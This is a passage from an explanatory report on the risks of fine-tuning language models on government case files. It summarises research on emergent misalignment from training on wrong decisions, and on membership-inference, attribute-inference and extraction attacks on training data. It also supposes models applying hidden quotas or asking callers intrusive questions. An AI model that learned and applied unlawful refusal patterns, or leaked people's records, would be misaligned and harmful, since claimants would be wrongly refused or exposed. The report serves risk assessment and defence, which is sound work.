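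The evidence suggests but does not prove that surviving belief causes the misalignment. The team tested only twelve facts, which also differ in other ways. The story and the instruction produced answers worded differently enough that a simple word count could distinguish them 89% of the time. The team also used only one resource-efficient method of fine-tuning and tested only Qwen and Gemma models.

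### From false answers to wrong decisions

The argument that case records could have this effect has five steps:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some files contain wrong decisions | Shown by appeals and reviews |
| The model can judge from the file that a decision is wrong | Assumed, though likely for some files |
| Fine-tuning makes the model produce such decisions anyway | Shown for false answers, and expected from the training loss |
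| The model still rates the right decision as more likely | Shown for false answers, assumed for casework |
| This conflict makes the model misbehave on other subjects | Supported by correlations for false answers, assumed for casework |

The second step excludes many wrong decisions because the model cannot tell that they are wrong. If an official refuses the benefit with the £16,000 savings limit to a claimant whose bank statement shows £12,000, the file contradicts the decision, and the model can detect the error as it would a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. A model might also recognise that a decision contradicts the published law, as it could with some of the false debts in older benefit files. But if £2,000 of the single parent's £17,200 belongs to her mother and nobody wrote that down, the model cannot detect the error. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues dropped facts like this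 from their experiment, because a model with no prior belief has no conflict to resolve. The errors most likely to cause emergent misalignment are therefore the ones a careful reviewer could find.

The fourth step is also open to doubt. A refusal letter usually describes the claim, cites a rule and explains how the rule applies, so it is more like the coherent story than the bare instruction. A model trained on such letters might come to accept the false reasoning, and behave better outside casework as a result. This would be bad for claimants, because the model that had most fully absorbed an unlawful rule could also do best on a general safety test.

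The proportion of bad examples also matters. Every answer in the most flawed dataset was wrong, whereas most agencies decide most cases correctly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were flawed, as part of a larger benchmark for predicting misalignment before training. Broad misalignment is far from automatic. Many of the datasets were designed to cause misbehaviour, but only about 22% of the test set's combinations of model, dataset and type of misbehaviour showed a clear increase after fine-tuning.

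Diluting the bad examples may also hide the problem instead of removing it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which models trained on diluted data passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the training data, and an agency's model would receive such prompts every day.

### Could correct decisions cause trouble too?

The five-step argument concerns mistakes, but training on lawful decisions can also give a model habits that are wrong elsewhere. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested the models in settings where the same behaviour was inappropriate. After fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy, and from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality.

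A fraud investigator, for example, may have good legal grounds to ask who sleeps at a claimant's home. If a model learned this habit from investigation files and an agency put the same model on a public helpline, it might ask callers questions that nobody had a right to ask. Removing wrong decisions from the training data wouldn't prevent this. The study did not use case files, so this example only illustrates the risk.

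### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Vetter and colleagues provide the best reason to doubt that case records would cause emergent misalignment. As far as they know, every earlier demonstration of emergent misalignment by ordinary fine-tuning used text written by a language model. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found many about villains, domination and abuse. They then fine-tuned three models on these documents.

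One version of the training data kept the human writing, cleaned up the formatting and paired each document with a question it could answer. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. In the other version, a language model used each document as inspiration for a new question and answer. Training on these pairs produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with only 5% incoherent. Pairs based on random documents generally caused less misalignment, so the subject matter contributed too.

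This comparison doesn't show whether training on case files would change a model's behaviour outside casework. Blog posts and descriptions of fictional villains are strange answers to a user's question, and training on them often left the models incoherent. The scoring rule doesn't count incoherent answers as misaligned, so the incoherence may have hidden some misalignment. Decision letters are also written by people, but they respond directly to a claim. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text.

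Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell in both directions, by 52.5% on average. This suggests that format matters even when a model has written all the text, but the experiment doesn't show what effect human phrasing would have.

The risk may therefore depend on what the agency wants the model to do:

- For scoring, the answers are one-word labels, a long way from the advice and conversation in most of the experiments.
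- For drafting, the agency would probably train on real decision letters. These are human-written, apart from standard paragraphs, but each one answers a particular claim.
- For advising staff, old files contain few ready-made questions and answers. The agency might have a language model write them from the files, as the developers of most legal datasets have done.

The third use, having a model rewrite the files, comes closest to the conditions in which researchers have found emergent misalignment. Rewriting could remove names and hostile language, but if the underlying decisions were wrong, it would also turn them into confident, model-written answers to questions, which is almost exactly what Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used.

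Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that training meant to improve the character of Anthropic's Claude models often changes their behaviour only in narrow contexts. In other experiments, Anthropic found that training on situations close to a misbehaviour test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about the company's principles for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably did carry over to very different situations.

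These findings suggest that training on a batch of bad refusals does not necessarily change a model's behaviour outside casework, and that good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to casework.

### Could a model learn an unwritten quota?

A model trained on case files may also learn things that no single file contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". No training example identified the place as Paris, yet the fine-tuned models could often name it. Across five such cities, they gave the right name 56% of the time.

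In the experiment closest to learning a refusal rate from case records, researchers trained models on individual flips of a biased coin, then asked for the probability of heads. The answers were not very accurate, but models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave more weight to 80% than models trained on a 70% coin. The researchers could use this difference to correctly identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

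To distinguish those coins with 90% confidence, the models needed to combine at least 122 flips. A standard approximation gives nearly the same number:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.28\left[\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + \sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right]}{p_2 - p_1}\right)^2$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. If an office refuses either 40% or 50% of similar claims, it takes about 160 files to tell which. Any agency large enough to train a model has far more than that, so its records contain ample evidence of the rate.

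A quota is harder for a model to learn than a rate. Suppose an office decides 100 claims a month and its manager insists on 40 refusals. If officials judged each claim separately with a 40% chance of refusal, the monthly total would usually fall between 30 and 50. With the quota, the total would be 40 every month. These steady totals are the evidence of the quota, but fine-tuning normally uses one file at a time in a shuffled order. To infer the rule, the model would have to combine dates and outcomes from thousands of files.

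One experiment in *Connecting the Dots* involved a similar difficulty. It trained models on the outputs of two hidden mathematical functions without naming either or mentioning that there were two. The models did better than the baseline at identifying the functions, but still poorly. The paper concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in realistic settings. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and today's models are much more capable than either, so the limits found in 2024 may no longer apply.

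A model could also reproduce the quota's effects without inferring that the quota exists. If officials who are behind on refusals refuse more claims in the last week of the month, the date on a file helps to predict the decision. A fine-tuned model might then refuse a claim on the 29th that it would have granted on the 9th. No experiment has shown this with case files, but the effect requires only an ordinary correlation in the training data.

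Models can also pick up a character from scattered clues in their training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in that century, even when the topic wasn't birds. Training on files from a fraud crackdown might similarly lead a model to behave like an official of that period, even after the policy has changed.

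The same ability might help an auditor. In research related to the bird-name study, models trained on insecure code could state that the code they wrote was insecure. An auditor could ask a fine-tuned model what share of claims it refuses, or whether the date affects its decisions. The answer would be a lead to check against the files, since models' accounts of their own decisions are often wrong.

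### A test on real case files

No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether training on government records causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 dataset files, covering 19 domains, from research on emergent misalignment and related effects. The domains include legal and financial advice, but legal advice is different from an official's decision on a claim.

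An agency could run the missing experiment with files whose decisions it has since corrected. It would fine-tune four copies of the same model:

| | Original human-written letters | Questions and answers written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Corrected decisions | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

If copy 1 behaved worse than copy 3, wrong decisions in ordinary letters would be enough to cause the problem. If only copy 2 did worse than its control, the agency would have reason to avoid model-written training data. The researchers would need to match the four sets for length, share of refusals and level of detail in the reasoning. They could then repeat the experiment with wrong decisions in 10%, 25% and 50% of the files, since a realistic training set would contain both right and wrong decisions.

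Before training, the researchers should give the model each file without the decision and ask which outcome is right. This would separate the errors it can identify from those it can't. They would ask again after training to see whether it still favoured the right outcome. If the explanation in *Knowingly Wrong* applies to casework, misalignment should be greatest in models that identified the errors, learned to repeat them and still rated the right outcome as more likely.

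The test should include the usual questions about power and harm, as well as tasks an agency might give the model next, such as explaining appeal rights or summarising a complaint against an official. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 1% to 4%, the researchers would need about 420 independent answers from each copy. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent, so several hundred different questions would be much better than eight questions asked many times. The researchers would train each copy several times, as in the proposed test of refusal letters.

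## Can a model be made to reveal the people in its training records?

A model can, to some extent, be made to reveal the people in its training records. Researchers have recovered invented passwords and biographies from language models, and they can often tell whether a given text was in a model's fine-tuning data. But when one team fine-tuned models on real hospital records, it recovered very few exact names. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on government case files. The result would depend heavily on how the agency trained the model and how much the attacker already knew.

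Suppose a model is trained on the file of the single parent with £17,200 in savings, who wants her family's finances kept private. The model might later repeat part of the file, such as a sentence from her refusal letter. Its outputs might instead let someone work out only that her file was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Or they might let someone who already knows the rest of the file work out one missing fact, such as the size of her savings, which is called attribute inference. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leak. Attribute inference and the extraction of whole records are stronger attacks because they recover some or all of the record's contents.

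### Planting text to measure memorization

If a model completes someone's address correctly, it may have memorized the address or guessed it. To tell the difference, researchers plant invented text in the training data and check whether the model can complete it. A model that has never seen a random 16-digit number has a one in 100 million chance of producing the second half when given the first.

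In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and other material into that text. They chose at random how many copies of each to insert, from none to 256. The texts with no copies show how well a model can guess a text without having been trained on it.

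The models memorized more of the planted text when it had more copies, and the larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. The same number of copies had less effect when the rest of the training data was larger. The finished model had forgotten text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

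This is discouraging for anyone who wants to fine-tune on case files, because fine-tuning happens at the end of training and an agency's files are a tiny dataset compared with the web. However, Wei and colleagues planted their text during the original training, so applying their result to fine-tuning is an inference.

Repetition increases memorization because each copy of a record, and each extra pass through the data, adjusts the weights to make the record's words more likely. In the earlier savings example, the passes that made "Refused" more likely would also make the claimant's address more likely, if the address were part of the text the model had to produce. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that stopping fine-tuning at the right moment significantly reduces memorization with little loss of performance.

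Larger models have more weights in which to store details, but even a small number of weights can hold a lot. *A Study on the Extraction of Training Dataset from Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Vavekanand, Ruzimbaevich and Jumaniyozova, 2025) cites an estimate that a model can store at most about two bits of information per weight. The study mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a few added ones. It added about 42 million weights to a model with 7 billion. At two bits each, the added weights could in theory hold 1.6 million random 16-digit numbers.

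Vavekanand and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 20 passes through the invented details of 1,000 customers, including credit card numbers. Someone with direct access to the model could recover card numbers fairly easily, especially if it had been trained to predict the whole text and not only the reply to the customer. An agency that trains a model to reproduce entire case files would therefore take a greater risk than one that trains it to produce only the decision.

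Vavekanand and colleagues could extract a larger share of card numbers as the dataset grew, which seems to contradict the Hubble result. The results probably differ because the two teams added different kinds of data. Wei and colleagues added unrelated web text, which diluted the planted material. Vavekanand and colleagues added more customer records in the same format, and with a fixed number of passes, each new record also meant more training on that format. If this is right, an agency can't reduce the risk of extraction by adding more case files.

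### From 5% to 60% or more

Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, report that fine-tuning on repeated sensitive data raised leakage from 0–5% to 60–75%. Their detailed results are consistent with this summary:

| Model | Weights | Leakage before fine-tuning | Leakage after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 60.0% |
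| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 5.2% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 3.1% | 68.7% |

The paper also describes the average rise as "64.2%", but this figure is in percentage points. The average rate rose from 2.8% to 67.0%, which is about 24 times as high.

The setting was very artificial. The sensitive data consisted of invented passwords, access keys and card numbers in made-up conversations. The researchers gave the model part of a secret, tried several prompts and sampled several answers to each. They counted a leak if any answer contained the rest. Some secrets were also easy to guess, such as a card number made of four blocks of repeated digits in descending order. That may be why two of the models could complete some secrets before they were trained on any of them.

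The experiment shows that small models can memorize secrets that appear repeatedly in their fine-tuning data. This doesn't mean that an attacker could recover the details of 60% of the people in an agency's files, since most of those details would appear only a few times and in less predictable text.

### Names in hospital records

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available test to casework, from a hospital in Munich. The researchers fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write plans for patients' further treatment. Names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans, so the models never had to produce a name during training. To test for memorization, the researchers gave a model the 50 tokens just before a name in a real record and checked whether it continued with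 that name.

The models rarely revealed people in their training records. A Llama model with 1 billion weights produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one afterwards. A version with 8 billion weights produced 13 correct names before fine-tuning and 8 afterwards. The original models presumably guessed correctly because some names are common or can be inferred from the surrounding text. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned model would have mistaken such correct guesses for leaks.

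The attack worked better when the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name. In one run, the small model's correct answers rose from 25 to 91 after fine-tuning, but they still covered only 15 different names. The number of correct answers varied a lot between runs.

Szep and colleagues also counted answers that named anyone in the dataset, even if it was the wrong patient. The original small model produced 719 different names and the fine-tuned one 1,334, although again the results varied widely. The model seems to have learned which names occur in the hospital's files better than which record belonged to which patient. If the records came from a fraud unit or a clinic that treats a stigmatised illness, revealing that someone is in them could be harmful by itself.

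A name's frequency in the training data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers trained it far more aggressively. Szep and colleagues suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. If so, a model trained on benefit decisions might memorize a strict caseworker's name more readily than a claimant's, because the caseworker's name helps predict refusals.

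These results are somewhat reassuring for scoring but less so for drafting, because a decision letter usually begins with the claimant's name and address, and fine-tuning would train the model to produce them.

Removing duplicates helps, at least in web text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which privacy attacks became much less successful after researchers retrained models on data without repeated passages. But administrative records often repeat a person's details in different words across a claim, a renewal and an appeal, as the Dutch books of life also did. Software that looks for identical passages would miss many of these repeats. Wei and colleagues trained a Hubble model on reworded versions of the same biographies and could still recover personal details. With many versions, the larger model supplied facts from a name alone even better than one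 trained on exact copies.

### Testing whether someone was in the data

A membership inference attack uses the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on text it trained on. The attacker calculates a score s for a record, such as the loss, and asks how likely that score would be in each of two situations:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(s \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

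To test whether a model trained on a particular record, an attacker can compare how likely the model's score on that record would be if it had trained on the record and if it had not. The attacker estimates these two probabilities by training many similar models, some with the record and some without it, and comparing their scores. If the ratio of the first probability to the second is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the model trained on the record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues developed this method in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) notes that, by a classic theorem of statistics, no other test based on the same score can do better.

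Suppose the models trained with a particular record have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those trained without it have an average of 2.4. Both sets of losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the agency's model has a loss of 1.9, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(1.9-2.0)^2/(2 \times 0.2^2)}}{e^{-(1.9-2.4)^2/(2 \times 0.2^2)}} = e^{3} \approx 20$$

That score is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. Even so, the record may probably not have been there. If only one in a hundred of the people the attacker might test is in the data, the score raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%.

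The attacker needs separate estimates for each record because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard two-line refusal may have a low loss in every model, while a long letter full of unusual facts has a high one even in a model that trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that an attack that uses the same threshold for every text often can't tell a hard text the model trained on from an easy one it didn't.

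Training all those extra models takes a lot of computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that takes much less and needs only the fine-tuned model and the original one it came from. The attack uses the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. It adds up the increases in the right token's probability from fine-tuning at these places, separately adds up the decreases, and divides the total increase by the total decrease.

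Tokens that the model predicts wrongly can help show whether a text was in the training data, because training acts most strongly to raise the probability of tokens that the model had rated unlikely. The increase is often visible even when another token remains more probable. Training does not directly raise the probabilities of tokens in a text outside the training data.

### How many people would the attack wrongly name?

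Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge these attacks by how many people they correctly identify at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. Average accuracy can be misleading. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are in an agency's fraud files, an attack that labels everyone as absent is 99% accurate but identifies nobody.

Ilić and colleagues measured their attack at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. If the attack worked equally well on the fraud files, and the attacker tested all 100,000 names, the results would be:

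| How the agency fine-tuned | False positive rate | True positive rate | Correct hits | Wrong hits | Share of hits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1% | 99.0% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| All weights | 0.1% | 98.1% | 981 | 99 | 9% |
| LoRA | 1% | 17.6% | 176 | 990 | 85% |
| LoRA | 0.1% | 4.3% | 43 | 99 | 70% |

Even an attack that finds almost everyone in the files would, at a 1% false positive rate, wrongly flag 990 of every 99,000 people who are not in them. At 10%, it would wrongly flag 9,900. A journalist or blackmailer who trusted such a list could do great harm to people the agency had never investigated.

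The rates in the table come from 128-token passages, mostly news text, and the attacker had the exact wording of each passage. Few people have the exact text of a stranger's benefit file. An attacker might be able to reconstruct a standard letter from a template, a name and a date, but nobody seems to have measured how well the attack works on an imperfect reconstruction of a case file. LoRA's advantage is also uncertain, since Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting. The risk appears early in training. When they updated all the weights of a smaller model, the attack identified 54% of the training texts after one pass, at a 1% false positive rate, and 90% after three.

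In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) tested data closer to a register. They converted table rows to text, including rows from a US census dataset, and fine-tuned four models on them. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After three passes over the training data, the best result was 0.977 on Wikipedia tables and 0.715 on the census data.

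The census test also grouped people into blocks of 20 and checked whether a whole block had been in the training data. Telling whether one person had been in it would probably be harder. However, German and colleagues used older attacks, and these partly worked even when the attacker formatted the table differently from the training data. An attacker may not need to know exactly how an agency turned its register into text.

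### Do the attacks work on large models?

According to Wei and colleagues, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that attacks on models trained on web text did little better than chance unless the text had many duplicates. Some earlier attacks had seemed to work because researchers took training texts from before a certain date and comparison texts from after it, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer topics.

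In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacks were too weak or the task was too hard. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion weights so that they could run the full likelihood-ratio attack. The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained with a single pass through a typical amount of data. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. The setting was easy for the attacker because half of all the candidate texts were in the data.

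More passes through the training data made the models more vulnerable. One model had an AUC of 0.620 after a single pass. When the researchers used half as much data and went through it twice, the AUC rose to 0.744. Another model had an AUC of 0.797 after ten passes.

The sceptics can be right about models trained on the web and Ilić and colleagues right about fine-tuned ones, because fine-tuning usually involves several passes through a small dataset. An agency that makes three passes through 20,000 fraud files is clearly at greater risk than one that makes a single pass through millions of register entries. The second agency may be closer to the situation Hayes and colleagues studied, although its dataset would still be much smaller than the web.

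A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is safe, because attacks keep improving. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports another method that does much better than earlier ones at low false positive rates. Results also depend on the text used for testing. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* describes planted strings that are easier to detect after training. On one small fine-tuned model, a test detected 49.6% of these strings at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design.

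Hayes and colleagues also tried to make their model repeat the 713 training texts that the attack had correctly identified. The easiest text to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. An attacker can therefore learn that a text was in the training data even when it is practically impossible to make the model repeat it. An agency that tests only for repetition could miss this kind of leak, which is the one that matters most for some of its files.

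### When being in the file is the secret

If a model is trained on fraud-investigation files, the fact that someone's record was used is sensitive. An employer or an ex-partner who learns this also learns that the agency once suspected that person. The attack wouldn't reveal whether investigators found anything, and with a training set like Rotterdam's it would also expose the many people who had no recorded breach. Records of asylum claims, child-protection cases and homelessness services raise the same problem.

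Knowing that someone is in a complete population register reveals nothing about them, because everyone is in it. Even if the agency trains the model on a random half of the register, an attacker who discovers which half someone was in learns nothing about that person's life. The danger with such registers is attribute inference. The register may hold a person's income, diagnoses, past addresses and former partners, and an attacker who knows most of these could try to infer another from the model.

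The Hubble biographies offer some evidence on whether a model can be made to reveal the people in its training records. Each contained nine facts about an invented person, such as nationality, birthplace, university and email address. When Wei and colleagues gave the larger model most of a biography, it could supply a missing fact with nearly 100% accuracy after training on just 16 copies of it. It was far less accurate when given only the person's name. It also memorized some kinds of fact better than others, even within the same biography.

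An attacker's success also depends on how they ask the question, so a failed test shows only that one way of asking didn't work. Wei and colleagues also planted conversations between people with invented usernames and personalities. When they asked the model to pick the right personality for a username from ten options, it did little better than chance. When they reversed the question and asked for the username that matched a personality, it chose correctly up to 34% of the time.

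### A general pattern or a personal leak?

A model can make a correct guess about someone without ever having trained on their record. Suppose a woman left work at 52 and moved to a ground-floor flat near a hospital. A model trained on everyone else's records might give a 60% probability that she receives a disability benefit, because many people with similar histories do. If a model that also trained on her file gives 95%, the difference is the leak:

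$$\text{leak} = P_{\text{with her record}} - P_{\text{without her record}} = 0.95 - 0.60 = 0.35$$

The 60% reflects a general pattern, like the link between smoking and lung cancer, and deleting her record would not change it. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of training, restricts only the other 35 percentage points.

General patterns can still hurt people. An employer who got the 60% estimate might refuse to hire the woman, and it would be worse if the estimate were wrong. The personality predictions of the Danish model life2vec raise this concern without leaking anyone's file. An agency can reduce leaks by changing how it trains the model, but it can prevent harmful guesses only by restricting what people may ask and how they may use the answers.

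The two are harder to tell apart in a register because people's records overlap. The records of the woman's husband and children may also mention her address, her age and the date she moved. To find out what a model would output about her without training on her data, a tester would have to remove those entries too. If an agency deleted only her own record, its model could still reveal facts about her.

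### Why removing names isn't enough

An agency might try to prevent this by removing names before it trains the model, but names are hard to remove from free text. Szep and colleagues had to combine pattern-matching software, a language model and manual checks to find the names in the discharge summaries. Even removing every name would leave the rest of each person's history in the training data.

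Take Johan, from the Dutch example, who lived in one household from 5 January 2019 to 2 May 2020. Suppose that 10% of the 5.9 million Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 start living in a new household in a given year, spread evenly over the days. About 1,600 of them would start on the same day as Johan. If those stays end at random over the next five years, the number expected to end on the same day as his is

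$$\frac{5{,}900{,}000 \times 0.10}{365 \times (5 \times 365)} \approx 0.9$$

Two dates would therefore narrow 5.9 million people down to Johan and perhaps one stranger, not counting anyone who moved in and out with him. Adding his sex and year of birth would usually single him out. Real moves cluster at the start of the month, so some dates would narrow the search less, but a full life history contains many more than two dates.

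A few ordinary facts are enough to identify most people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode singled out 87% of Americans. A later estimate was 63%. Family details narrow the possibilities further, since few women in any town have twins born in March 2015 and a younger son born in June 2018.

Case notes can be even more revealing. A note that says "The claimant is the village's only dentist and her brother is in prison" contains no name, date or address, but everyone in the village would know who she is. Replacing exact dates with years would make people harder to identify, but it would also remove information the model might need, such as whether a claimant reported a change on time.

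### Who could mount an attack?

Most of these attacks need access to the model and some knowledge of the person. The strongest also need the probabilities behind the model's answers, which public chatbots seldom show. People differ a great deal in what they have:

| Person | Access to the model | Knowledge of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger using a public helpline | Written answers only | Little |
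| Relative or ex-partner using the same helpline | Written answers only | Dates, addresses, jobs and family ties |
| Caseworker | Written answers, every working day | Letter formats, local people and parts of related files |
| Technical staff or contractor | Probabilities, and often the weights | Possibly the training records themselves |

An agency that uses a model for scoring, drafting or advising staff doesn't need to open it to the public, so most outsiders couldn't query it. The main exception is someone who steals the weights. If the agency started from a freely available model such as Llama, the thief could download the original too. They would then have both models that the attack by Ilić and colleagues requires, and nobody could limit the number of attempts.

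Staff with ordinary access are a more likely threat. They know how the agency writes its letters, and they may know enough about a neighbour or former partner to ask the model for a missing fact, which is when the Hubble attacks worked best. Their questions would also look normal, because asking about claimants is part of their job. Officials misused records before language models existed. In 1997, the US Congress made it a crime for tax officials to look at returns without authorisation, after staff had browsed them out of curiosity.

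Agencies commonly limit which files each official can open and log who opened them. Those limits don't carry over to a model fine-tuned on the files, which might answer a caseworker's question about a neighbour whose file the caseworker isn't allowed to open. The agency could log the questions too, but if the caseworker describes the neighbour by dates and family instead of by name, a reviewer may not realise that the question is about a real person.

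The hospital results suggest that most attempts to get an exact name would fail, though the success rate is hard to estimate. There seems to be no public case of an official extracting a claimant's record from a fine-tuned model. A model can also leak personal data without an attacker. If it drafts hundreds of letters a day, it might put one claimant's address in another's letter. An official in a hurry could miss the error, and even one who noticed might not know whether the address was invented or belonged to someone in the training data.

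## Which safeguards reduce these risks, and what do they cost?

Random checks are the most cost-effective safeguard. In a simulation based on US tax audits, choosing a tenth of the cases at random cut a model's error about the wider population by more than half. Revenue fell by about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. Differential privacy, which limits each person's influence on a model, has a larger drawback. It defeated a simple attack on models trained on hospital records but lowered their scores by more than a third. Remedies for emergent misalignment can succeed on general tests but fail when a prompt resembles the training data, as most prompts in casework would. Human reviewers catch some mistakes, but an agency has to test the reviewers to find out how many.

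### Paying for random checks

A simple remedy for the selective labels problem is to check some cases that nobody had a reason to suspect. The usual objection is that most of these checks find little. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured this drawback using the IRS's research audits. Since they knew the result of every audit, they could simulate different selection rules for the years 2006 to 2014. Each rule picked 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and a model learned from the results. They then compared the estimated average underreporting with the true average.

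| Rule for choosing returns | Tax found in total | Average error in the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Higher chance for higher predicted amounts | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

The third rule gives every return some chance of an audit, then weights audited returns more heavily if they were unlikely to be chosen. Its estimates are nearly right on average, but individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample. An agency that needs a dependable figure every year would still want a larger share of audits chosen at random.

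A face-to-face US tax audit costs $6,418 on average, and one by post costs $564 (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025). A thousand random checks would cost about $6.4 million in person or $0.6 million by post. But postal checks would produce worse labels, because an unanswered letter usually counts as an error.

In January 2026, France's family benefits agency, CNAF, replaced a model that fifteen organisations had challenged in court with one trained entirely on random checks. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the new model learned from 12,000 randomly selected files. The agency will keep it fixed for several years instead of updating it with the results of the checks it prompts, which prevents a feedback loop.

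Random labels have not settled the dispute over fairness, because the model still targets only overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months. It ignores underpayments, although these make up a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks correct. CNAF justifies this on the grounds that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. Errors are also more common in benefits that depend on frequent income declarations, so the low earners who receive these benefits get higher scores.

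SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement from the coalition behind the court case, accuses CNAF of deliberately targeting the most disadvantaged people. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), by the French rights ombudsman (Défenseur des droits), also criticises benefit-control algorithms, calling the justification for unequal treatment approximate and the evaluation of its effects deficient. Minutes of CNAF's ethics committee (CNAF, 2025) state that the only alternative to using people's economic situation is random selection, which would mean giving up the model. That may be true of the inputs, but CNAF could still have the model predict large errors in either direction, so that some of the checks would go to people it owes money.

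### Repairing the old labels

Appeal outcomes are a cheap source of corrections, but they correct few of the mistakes. Suppose an agency refuses 3,000 of 10,000 similar claims, and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. As in the earlier example, 100 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 60 win. A model trained on the original decisions learns a refusal rate of 30%, while the correct rate is 20%. Deleting the 60 overturned refusals lowers the learned rate to 29.6%, and relabelling them as awards lowers it to 29.4%.

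Relabelling cases overturned on appeal is usually better than deleting them, since they often involve the borderline facts that the model most needs to learn. To find the other 940 mistakes, the agency would have to look at cases nobody appealed. Independent reviewers could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about four percentage points by re-deciding a random 500 of the 3,000 refusals. The agency would then at least know whether the records were fit for training.

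Correcting wrong decisions in case files might also reduce emergent misalignment. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on the true versions of their 12 facts, the models misbehaved no more often than before. Nobody has tested whether training on corrected files has the same effect.

Separating mistakes from fraud requires a second label. CNAF treats fraud as a separate finding that depends on intent, and only 7% of the checks prompted by its older model in 2024 found fraud. But with two labels, each has fewer examples. Of the 12,000 random files, 18% (about 2,160) had a large and lasting overpayment. If one in ten of those were deliberate, there would be only about 216 examples of fraud.

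Reweighting the files takes almost no effort to try, but in Amsterdam it reversed the bias on live cases instead of removing it. It may also weaken privacy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that fairness methods generally increase the influence of under-represented people's data on a model, so the model memorizes that data more strongly. If Rotterdam had given extra weight to the 52 people under 27 in its training set, they might have become easier to identify.

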